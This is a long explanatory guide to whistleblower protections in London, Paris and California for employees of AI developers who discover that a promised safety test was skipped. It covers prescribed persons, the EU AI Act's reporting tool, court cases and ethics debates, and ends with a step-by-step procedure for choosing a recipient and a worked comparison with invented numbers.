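The step for telling a minister doesn't help staff at a private company such as Google DeepMind. The step for telling a legal adviser is more helpful, and the American laws that might cover the engineer have no equivalent to it.

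Under the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, telling an outsider counts as telling the employer if the worker follows a procedure that the employer has authorised. If a developer formally invited its London staff to take concerns to an evaluator such as METR, telling METR could therefore have the same protection as telling a manager, whereas staff in California have no such clear rule.

### When fear of a cover-up is enough

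A worker who wants to tell someone outside the first four steps, without relying on the rule for exceptionally serious failures, has to meet one of these conditions:

- The worker reasonably believes that the employer will punish them if they tell the employer or a prescribed person.
- No prescribed person covers the matter, and the worker reasonably believes that telling the employer would probably lead someone to hide or destroy evidence.
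- The worker has already given the employer or a prescribed person substantially the same information.

The condition about evidence may not cover a researcher who goes straight to a journalist because they think a manager will delete the test records. The company could argue that the researcher should have gone to a regulator on the list, even one that knows nothing about AI. If that argument succeeded, fear of a cover-up would not be enough, and the researcher would have to show a reasonable fear of punishment instead.

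It is safer to tell someone on the earlier steps first. An email to a senior manager meets the last condition, even if nobody replies. A tribunal will still ask whether going further was reasonable, taking into account who received the information, how serious the failure was, and what the company did or could have been expected to do about the earlier report. Going further would be easier to defend if the recipient were a government laboratory rather than a tabloid, and if the person had waited a month rather than an hour.

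The rule for exceptionally serious failures doesn't require an earlier report or fear of a cover-up. The law doesn't define "exceptionally serious", and the government's guidance, *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons*, leaves tribunals and courts to decide case by case. Failing to test whether an AI model would help with biological weapons might qualify. But a worker who reasonably thought the failure exceptionally serious could still lose if the tribunal disagreed, for example because another test had covered the same danger.

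A worker who wins a claim for dismissal can receive unlimited compensation. Since 2013, a bad motive has not removed the protection, though it can reduce the compensation by up to 25%. A dismissed worker can also ask for an order that continues their pay until the full hearing, but has only seven days to apply.

### Whom Google DeepMind's staff can tell

Britain's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the government, was not a prescribed person in November 2025, although it would be the natural place to take a technical concern. It tests advanced models, so its staff could quickly judge whether a missing test mattered. Ministers have since changed the list of prescribed persons in an order that took effect on 2 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026 Work package* (2026). One addition was the regulator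 of private security guards, as the government announced in *Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place* (2026).

The Institute was very probably not another prescribed person. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee on human rights pointed out that the Institute had no statutory power and that developers dealt with it voluntarily, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. A researcher can still be protected when telling the Institute, but only by meeting the same conditions as for telling a newspaper.

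The government's published list, *Whistleblowing*, includes several bodies that could take part of a concern about AI:

- The Health and Safety Executive covers dangers to the public that arise from people's work.
- The Competition and Markets Authority covers goods and services that harm consumers' interests.
- The Information Commissioner covers breaches of data protection law.
- Ofcom, the communications regulator, covers online services under the Online Safety Act.
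- The Secretary of State for Business and Trade covers fraud and other misconduct by companies.

The Health and Safety Executive's formal remit seems to fit the missing test best. It is broad enough to include a model that endangers the public, and the worker needs only a reasonable belief that the matter falls within it. But the agency's inspectors might not know what to do with the report, since they mostly deal with places like factories and building sites. If the company had told customers that it ran the test, the Competition and Markets Authority might understand the problem more easily.

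*Blowing the whistle to a prescribed person*, a 2014 guide from the business department (BIS), explains that a member of the House of Commons can receive a disclosure about any matter that the order assigns to a listed recipient. An MP therefore covers a much wider range of subjects than any one regulator. The MP cannot order the company to run a test, but can question ministers and pass the matter to a select committee. An 1892 statute also makes it a crime to punish someone for giving evidence to a parliamentary committee, unless they gave it in bad faith.

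The Commons committee on business and science has heard from former AI employees, who described contracts and financial pressures that discourage staff from raising concerns. The committee called for protected channels for whistleblowers and a new regulator, separate from the Institute, that could stop dangerous training or delay a release, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The separation makes sense because the Institute needs developers' cooperation to do its research and might hesitate to punish them. A member of the House of Lords has proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to give the Institute statutory powers, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. A power to inspect models wouldn't by itself make the Institute a prescribed person.

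### A ban on criticism for life

In October 2026 Andreas Kirsch published a clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024 with Google DeepMind. Kirsch, a senior research scientist, had just left the company over its military work. He wrote that the clause "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, he had objected to it in a formal disclosure in September, without result. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had also resigned, told the BBC that in principle she could never criticise Google.

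Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act voids any clause in an employment contract or settlement agreement to the extent that it would stop a protected disclosure. Someone who reads only the contract wouldn't know this. One employee thought an unenforceable ban was meant "to basically intimidate people".

On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. A spokesperson later added that contracts for new staff no longer extended the ban beyond their employment. The employees also want Google to remove the clause from existing contracts, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. This is reasonable, since a promise in an internal message is easier to withdraw than a contract term.

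Section 43J also leaves much speech unprotected. A researcher who reveals that the company broke a safety rule may be making a protected disclosure, but one who says that Google shouldn't work with armies may only be disagreeing with a lawful policy. The ban could still apply to the second researcher if Google changed its mind.

Two other British limits on non-disclosure agreements cover different subjects and don't help someone who wants to report a skipped safety test. Since October 2025, an agreement cannot stop victims of crime from telling the police, a lawyer and certain others about the crime. The Employment Rights Act 2025 will void agreements that stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination, once that section takes effect.

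### The EU's choice between company and authority

The EU adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019, and each member state had to write it into national law. Many were late, and in March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined five of them. The directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety, consumer protection and data protection. It covers the self-employed, job applicants and suppliers' staff as well as employees, so a freelance red-teamer in Paris is much better protected than one in San Francisco.

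Article 10 lets the person report to the company first or go directly to a public authority. The directive encourages internal reports where the company can deal with the problem and the person sees no risk of retaliation, but doesn't require them for protection, so a researcher who distrusts the manager doesn't have to prove a conflict of interest before approaching an authority. Companies with at least 50 workers must also appoint an impartial person or department to handle internal reports, which SB 53 doesn't require. A manager who had approved the release in question would be hard to call impartial.

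Under Article 11, a national authority normally has to acknowledge a report within seven days, follow it up diligently, and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. If the matter belongs to a different authority, it has to pass the report on securely and tell the person who made it. Such a rule might have helped David Lochridge, whose warning about the Titan submersible was lost between two American agencies. Britain's whistleblowing law places no general duty on prescribed persons to investigate.

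The directive also deals with an authority that has a conflict of its own. Under Article 15, a person can go public after an authority has failed to take appropriate action in time. They can also do so immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe one of the following:

- The breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- Reporting to the authority would bring a risk of retaliation.
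- The authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for example because someone may destroy evidence or because the authority may be colluding with the wrongdoer.

If Germany had already applied the directive, a Wirecard employee who had seen BaFin file a criminal complaint against journalists could have made a fair argument under the last of these. The person needs grounds specific to the case, such as an official who shares reports with the company's executives. A vague feeling that governments like AI companies would not be enough.

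If an employer punishes someone after they make a report, the EU directive requires the person to show only that they made the report and suffered harm. The employer then has to prove that it acted for another reason. Trevor Murray's dispute with UBS was partly about what an American employee must show before the burden of proof moves to the employer.

### The AI Act and its reporting tool

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies the directive to breaches of the Act in a single sentence. The accompanying explanation, reproduced in law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 172*, is almost as short. The protection has applied since 2 August 2026. Before then, staff had to connect their concern to another field the directive covered, such as data protection. Amendments in 2026 postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems but didn't change the date for Article 87.

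The postponement still matters, because an employee can't report a breach of a duty that doesn't apply yet. But since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. According to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*, the safety rules bind developers that used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office decides otherwise. That is a tenth of California's threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of a code of practice that explains how to comply and includes whistleblower protection.

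The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these models and can demand information from developers. In November 2025 it opened an online tool for reporting breaches. Coventry University's *AI whistleblowers* describes the tool as anonymous and confidential. People can write in any official EU language, then read updates and answer questions through a secure inbox without giving their names.

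Someone who reports to an EU body has the same protection as someone who reports to a national authority. However, the deadlines in Article 11 apply to national authorities, and Article 87 sets none for the AI Office. A person who needs a reply by a firm date may want to tell a national authority as well.

### When the press is the only effective recipient

The European Court of Human Rights has its own test for people who go to the press. It isn't an EU court, and its rulings bind Britain as well as France.

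Iacob Guja ran the press office of Moldova's Prosecutor General. A senior member of parliament had written to the Prosecutor General about a criminal case against four police officers, apparently to protect them. In January 2003 Guja gave a newspaper that letter and another from a deputy minister, and he lost his job in March. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that his dismissal violated his freedom of expression. An official should normally tell a superior or another competent authority first, but the Prosecutor General had known about the letter for about six months, showed no sign of responding, and seemed to have given in to the pressure. The court saw no effective alternative to going to the newspaper.

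To decide such cases, the court considers:

- whether the person had another effective way to report;
- how much the public needed the information;
- whether the information was authentic;
- how much harm the disclosure did to the employer;
- whether the person acted in good faith;
- how severe the punishment was.

Moldova gave Guja his job back in 2008 and dismissed him again within days. The court found a second violation in 2018.

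Raphaël Halet's case is closer to the problem of AI dangers that involve no lawbreaking. He worked in Luxembourg for the accounting firm PwC and gave a journalist 16 documents showing how its multinational clients paid very little tax, mostly by lawful means. Luxembourg's courts fined him €1,000 because they thought the documents revealed too little new information to justify the harm to PwC.

In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the court restated the *Guja* test and ruled for Halet by 12 votes to 5. It accepted that the public can have an interest in lawful conduct that is open to serious criticism, or even in information that contributes to a public controversy. It also accepted that going directly to the media may be the only effective option when the conduct is lawful and part of the employer's normal business. A manager is unlikely to treat the company's ordinary work as misconduct, and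 a regulator may have no rule to enforce.

An AI researcher could use the same reasoning about a dangerous but lawful model. But the court decides whether a disclosure was justified only after it has been made, and Halet waited more than ten years for a final ruling. The court also hears cases only against governments, so a researcher would first have to persuade a national court to apply the test to a private employer.

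### The same concern in London, Paris and San Francisco

Suppose the engineer's company has offices in all three cities, and a researcher in each finds that nobody ran the promised test. The model is on sale in the EU, and the manager who approved its release would normally receive the concern. The table covers the case where each researcher has reasonable grounds and the San Francisco researcher is a covered employee under SB 53.

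| Question | London | Paris | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the researcher go to a public authority without telling the company first? | Yes, to a prescribed person whose remit fits | Yes, to a national authority or the AI Office | Yes, to the state attorney general |
| Can they go directly to the government's AI specialists? | Only on the conditions for a wider disclosure | Yes, to the AI Office | Yes for a breach of law, but doubtful for a lawful danger |
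| Does the law cover a danger that breaks no law? | Yes, if it threatens health or safety | Yes, if it threatens the public interest | Only if the risk is catastrophic |
| Can they tell a newspaper? | Yes, on the conditions for a wider disclosure | Yes, if an authority fails to act in time or an exception applies | No |

In Paris, French law protects more reports than the directive does. It covers people who report a threat to the general interest even if nobody has broken a rule, provided they act in good faith and aren't paid for reporting. A researcher who can't work out which authority is responsible can ask the Defender of Rights, an independent French ombudsman. The ombudsman can also give an opinion on whether the researcher qualifies as a whistleblower.

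The researcher in Paris has the clearest route for this concern, because the AI Office has the expertise and the legal power to question the company. The researcher in London has more choices but more conditions to check. They could email a senior manager who had no part in the release, keep a dated copy, and write to the Health and Safety Executive and an MP. If nothing happened, they would have a good case for telling the AI Security Institute and a somewhat weaker one for telling a journalist.

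The London researcher could use the AI Office's tool too, since anyone can send it information. But the AI Office isn't on the British list, so if the company traced the report and dismissed the researcher, a British tribunal would apply the conditions for a wider disclosure. Passing the records to the colleague in Paris has a similar problem, because a colleague with no authority to receive concerns may not count as the employer.

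## How can an employee compare recipients and decide?

The law often allows an employee to report to any of several recipients but doesn't specify which to approach first. The engineer with the missing test can tell a senior colleague or California's attorney general, and a researcher in Paris can start with the company or with an authority. Philosophers have long argued about the order, mostly by asking when an employee may go outside the company.

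### Should the company always hear first?

The best-known answer comes from the philosopher Richard De George. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes his rule of thumb for engineers who worry about a product's safety. They may go public if three conditions hold:

- The product will do serious and considerable harm.
- They have told their superiors.
- Their immediate superiors did not satisfy them, and they then exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

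Going public becomes a duty only if the employee also has both documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

Starting inside makes sense because the company can usually fix the problem fastest. The employee may also be wrong, and a mistaken outside report can damage a sound product and use up investigators' time. Colleagues may lose their jobs over a disclosure, as Novakovic (2023) notes in *Corporate whistleblowing*. Many business ethicists also think that employees owe their firm some loyalty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, though Ronald Duska argued that employment is only an exchange of money for labour. Even if Duska is right, the case for starting inside still holds, because the employee may be mistaken.

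Critics answer that the rule fails when the internal channels have a conflict of interest. Kumar and Santoro's *A Justification of Whistleblowing* is mainly about government secrets, but it describes a problem that any employee could face. Someone may report corruption to an internal committee that lacks independence or takes part in the corruption. If they already knew the report was unlikely to succeed, they have accepted an unreasonable risk of retaliation for very little benefit.

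Trying every channel first can also take too long. Novakovic describes how Jeff Morris spent five years trying to get the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the financial regulator to deal with harmful advice to elderly customers before he went to the media in 2013. In *Whistleblowing and Employee Loyalty*, Purdy (2019) cites the philosopher Robert Larmer for two generally accepted exceptions to reporting internally first: when the danger is immediate, and when the employer could remove or hide evidence.

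These objections don't overturn the rule. Kumar and Santoro themselves think that going outside a public organisation is unjustified when it has an established procedure for dealing with concerns. A softer version of De George's conditions, in TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, seems right. It requires only as many internal steps as are reasonable given the danger to others and the employee's own safety. De George's rule of thumb was also about telling the public. A confidential report to an attorney general does much less damage if it proves mistaken, so it should require fewer attempts inside the company first.

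Most successful whistleblowers seem to report internally first. *Call on AI companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites SEC data showing that three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to resolve the matter internally. The figure excludes people whose tips did not earn an award.

Michael Davis, another philosopher, thinks the duty to speak comes from complicity, not from preventing harm. In his view, employees must speak if they believe that their firm is doing serious wrong and that their own work will contribute to it unless they reveal what they know. Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argues against basing the duty on harm prevention with the case of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who testified about the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. His testimony could not save the crew, who had already died, yet people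 regard him as a model whistleblower.

The Stanford Encyclopedia notes the awkward result that former employees, such as the tobacco researcher Jeffrey Wigand, would not count as whistleblowers. *On complicity theory* (Kline, 2006) defended the older view, arguing that Davis had misread the model cases and could not explain why the public encourages whistleblowers despite the cost to companies. Kline's second point is persuasive. Preventing harm is also the better guide to choosing a recipient, because it requires someone who can act. But Davis explains why the engineer can't treat silence as neutral. The engineer's job is to review safety records, and other people may rely on that review.

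### A procedure in seven steps

The steps below are general information, not legal advice. A lawyer who knows the employee's contract and their state's laws may have good reasons to change them.

1. **State the concern in a sentence.** "Nobody ran the test that the framework promises" describes a breach of law. "This model could help someone make a nerve agent" describes a danger. "Our tests are too weak" may be a disagreement, which calls for a second technical opinion before a disclosure. If a concern is both a breach and a danger, the report should state both, because more laws protect reports of lawbreaking.

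2. **Write down who decided, who gains and who reports to whom.** The list should include whoever would investigate. Company policies may not settle this. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, finds it unclear how far OpenAI's process is separate from its lawyers, human resources staff and executives. In January 2026 OpenAI was still the only major AI company to have published its full policy.

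3. **Rule out conflicted recipients.** A conflict rules a recipient out if they could bury the report without anyone else noticing. A weaker tie is only a reason for caution.

4. **Compare the others.** The useful questions concern independence, jurisdiction, power, expertise, confidentiality and legal protection. Jurisdiction and protection come first, because a clear explanation can make up for a recipient's lack of expertise but cannot give an agency legal authority.

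5. **Choose one recipient or several.** Telling one person keeps the circle small. Telling two who answer to different people makes the report harder to bury. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a ladder for outside evaluators, from a senior safety employee to an independent body and, in exceptional cases, the government. A ladder suits a concern that can wait, but simultaneous reports are better when time is short or the employee can't tell who is implicated.

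6. **Disclose the minimum needed.** The report should explain what happened, when, how the employee knows and which records would prove it. Kumar and Santoro would exclude anything the employee knows to be false or lacks adequate evidence for. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Fifteen lessons learned* similarly recommends a clear timeline and sticking to what the employee can prove.

7. **Record the report and set a date for going further.** The employee's lawyer can keep a dated copy. As a benchmark, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, cite the European rule of an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months. Three months is too long for a dangerous model that customers are already using, so two weeks might be a better limit there.

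Step 6 addresses an objection from the political theorist Rahul Sagar. He argues that people who leak government secrets seldom know everything the decision-makers knew, so they can't foresee the consequences. Kumar and Santoro reply that every choice under uncertainty has this problem, and that good evidence of a serious wrong can still justify disclosure. The engineer can admit that another test may have covered the same danger and still report the missing test accurately.

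### Why the lawyer comes early

Washingtonian (2025) advised federal workers to have an experienced lawyer by the time they take a concern outside the government. Private-sector employees may need one sooner, because even an internal report can affect their legal position. Paul Somers, for example, had no protection under Dodd-Frank because he had told only his employer. The best time to see a lawyer is after writing the one-sentence statement and before telling anyone else, unless someone is in immediate danger.

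A lawyer can also work out what the employee stands to lose. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44 to 57% in shares or similar awards. They warn that foreign staff who lose their jobs may lose their visas too, which would make it harder to pursue a claim in court.

In some states, an employer can argue that safety staff who report a problem were just doing their job, not blowing the whistle, because their ordinary work includes finding problems. A lawyer can help word the report so that nobody mistakes it for a routine review note.

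Some material needs separate advice before the employee copies, sends or even describes it:

- Model weights: an investigator rarely needs them to establish that a test was missing. Copying them could look like theft and create a new danger if someone stole the copy.
- Trade secrets: the federal immunity has limits, so a lawyer should check that the recipient and the purpose qualify.
- Classified material: even the employee's own lawyer may not have permission to see it. The employee can say that classified material is involved without describing it, and ask for a lawyer with the right clearance.
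- Export-controlled material: showing controlled technical information to a foreign national can count as an export, even inside the United States. The foreign national could be a colleague or someone at the lawyer's firm.

Protect Democracy's *Speaking up from within the government* (2026), a checklist for government staff, recommends consulting a lawyer if a specific law or legal privilege covers the information, or if the employee isn't sure. AI staff would be wise to do the same. Confidentiality obligations can still apply after an employee leaves. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement but remained bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

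### The missing test

The engineer's concern is a breach of SB 53 and may also be a danger. In the table, the engineer is a covered employee.

| Recipient | Independence | Jurisdiction and power | Expertise | Confidentiality | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager | None, approved the release | Can ask for the test | High | None | Yes |
| Senior safety colleague outside the release | Good, if their own boss had no part in it | Can order the test | High | Depends on the colleague | Yes, if a covered employee with authority to correct the problem |
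| Anonymous internal channel | Depends on who investigates | Can start an inquiry and inform directors | Varies | Anonymous, but the details may identify the engineer | Yes |
| Board or its safety committee | Good, unless it approved the omission | Can question executives, and may be able to stop a release | Often limited | Executives may guess the source | Probably, if the report goes to the whole board |
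| California's attorney general | Good | Can demand records and sue over the broken promise | Limited | Good during the initial review, less certain later | Yes |
| SEC | Good | Only if the company misled investors | Limited on AI | Can be anonymous through a lawyer | Yes, for a securities violation |
| CAISI | Mixed, as its department also promotes AI | No power to compel | High | No known channel for staff | Yes for lawbreaking, doubtful for a lawful danger |
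| Newspaper | Good | Publicity only | Varies | A promise from the journalist | No |

The employee can rule out the manager, despite the legal protection for telling them. The newspaper and CAISI are poor first choices because neither can compel an answer, and the newspaper offers no protection. Tyler Shultz, who went to a director and a state agency before the press reported on Theranos, advises in The Tech Worker Handbook that "[t]alking to a reporter should not be your first step."

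After the engineer has consulted a lawyer, and perhaps an independent technical expert, the next step depends on what the engineer knows about the people above the manager.

If a senior safety colleague clearly had no part in the release and doesn't work for anyone who did, the engineer can first send that colleague a short email asking them to run the test, preserve the records and reply within two weeks. If nobody orders the test by then, the engineer writes to the attorney general. Writing to the colleague first gives the company a chance to correct a simple mistake, and the deadline limits how long customers use an untested model.

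If the engineer can't establish who agreed to skip the test, they should tell the attorney general first. They can then report internally the same day, naming the manager and asking for an investigator who had no part in the release. That way, the attorney general would already have an account of the records if somebody altered them.

### Changing one fact at a time

*The engineer is a contractor.* Confidentiality now matters more than speed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called whether to extend whistleblower protection to people such as contractors a central question, but SB 53 does not cover them and section 1102.5 may help only some of them. The safest route is probably for a lawyer to approach the attorney general without naming the client. The lawyer should also check whether the federal contractor law applies.

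*No law is broken.* Suppose the company never promised the test, but the engineer thinks the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The attorney general can receive the report under SB 53 if the risk is catastrophic, but may have no clear legal basis for acting on it. The board can stop a release even if no law is broken, so it is now a better choice than the attorney general, provided its members had no part in the decision. Reporting to the attorney general is still worthwhile because it creates a protected record that the office can pass to the legislature. If the danger is too small to count as catastrophic, the engineer has little protection in California and should get advice before reporting it, even internally.

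If harm is days away, the engineer needs someone who can switch the model off or block access to it today. There is no time to try recipients one by one, so the engineer should phone a senior person with that power and contact the attorney general at the same time. If lives are at risk, the engineer should also tell the police or the FBI immediately. If only the manager who approved the release can turn the model off in time, that manager may be worth telling too, as long as someone outside the company also knows. The emergency wouldn't give the engineer legal protection for calling a newspaper, although it might in London or Paris.

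*The board approved the decision.* If executives told the directors that every test was complete, the directors may be angry to learn otherwise and have good reason to investigate. If the directors knowingly agreed to skip the test, everyone inside the company answers to people who made the decision, and the attorney general becomes the first choice. The engineer can tell the attorney general that board minutes exist and roughly when the board met, without copying the minutes. OpenAI might be a partial exception, because the chair of its safety committee doesn't sit on the corporation's board.

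### Delay and tip-offs in numbers

A calculation with invented numbers can show how these judgements affect the choice between a board committee and the attorney general. Suppose the committee would get the test run in one month and the attorney general in six, and each would act on 60% of reports like this one. A director might also tip off an executive, who would then hide the evidence and stop the committee from acting.

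The chance that the committee gets the test run before any harm occurs is:

(chance of no tip-off) × (chance that it acts) × (chance of no harm in one month)

The calculation for the attorney general leaves out the risk of a tip-off but includes the risk of harm over six months. If that risk is 5% a month, adding the monthly risks gives 30%. With a 10% risk of a tip-off, the committee's chance is 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.95, or about 51%. The attorney general's is 0.60 × 0.70, or 42%.

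| Invented risk of harm per month | Invented risk of a tip-off | Board committee | Attorney general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 51% | 42% |
| 5% | 40% | 34% | 42% |
| 12% | 40% | 32% | 17% |

If the risk of a tip-off rises to 40%, the attorney general becomes the better choice. If the monthly risk of harm also rises to 12%, the committee is better again, because six months is then too long to wait. At the lower risk of harm, the two are equally good when the chance of a tip-off is about 26%, so the engineer only needs to judge whether a tip-off is clearly more or less likely than one in four.

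Telling both recipients could be better than telling only one. In the middle row, the combined chance is about 61%. This assumes that a tip-off can't spoil the report to the attorney general and that the two recipients decide independently. The second assumption is optimistic, since weak evidence would deter both.

The result also depends heavily on these estimates. If the attorney general would act on only 45% of such reports, the committee would be slightly ahead in the middle row, at 34% to about 32%. No published figures show whether 45% or the original estimate is closer to the truth. The calculation leaves out the engineer's job, visa and legal protection, and the harm that a mistaken report could do to colleagues. The engineer would still have to decide how much personal risk to accept for a better chance of getting the test run.
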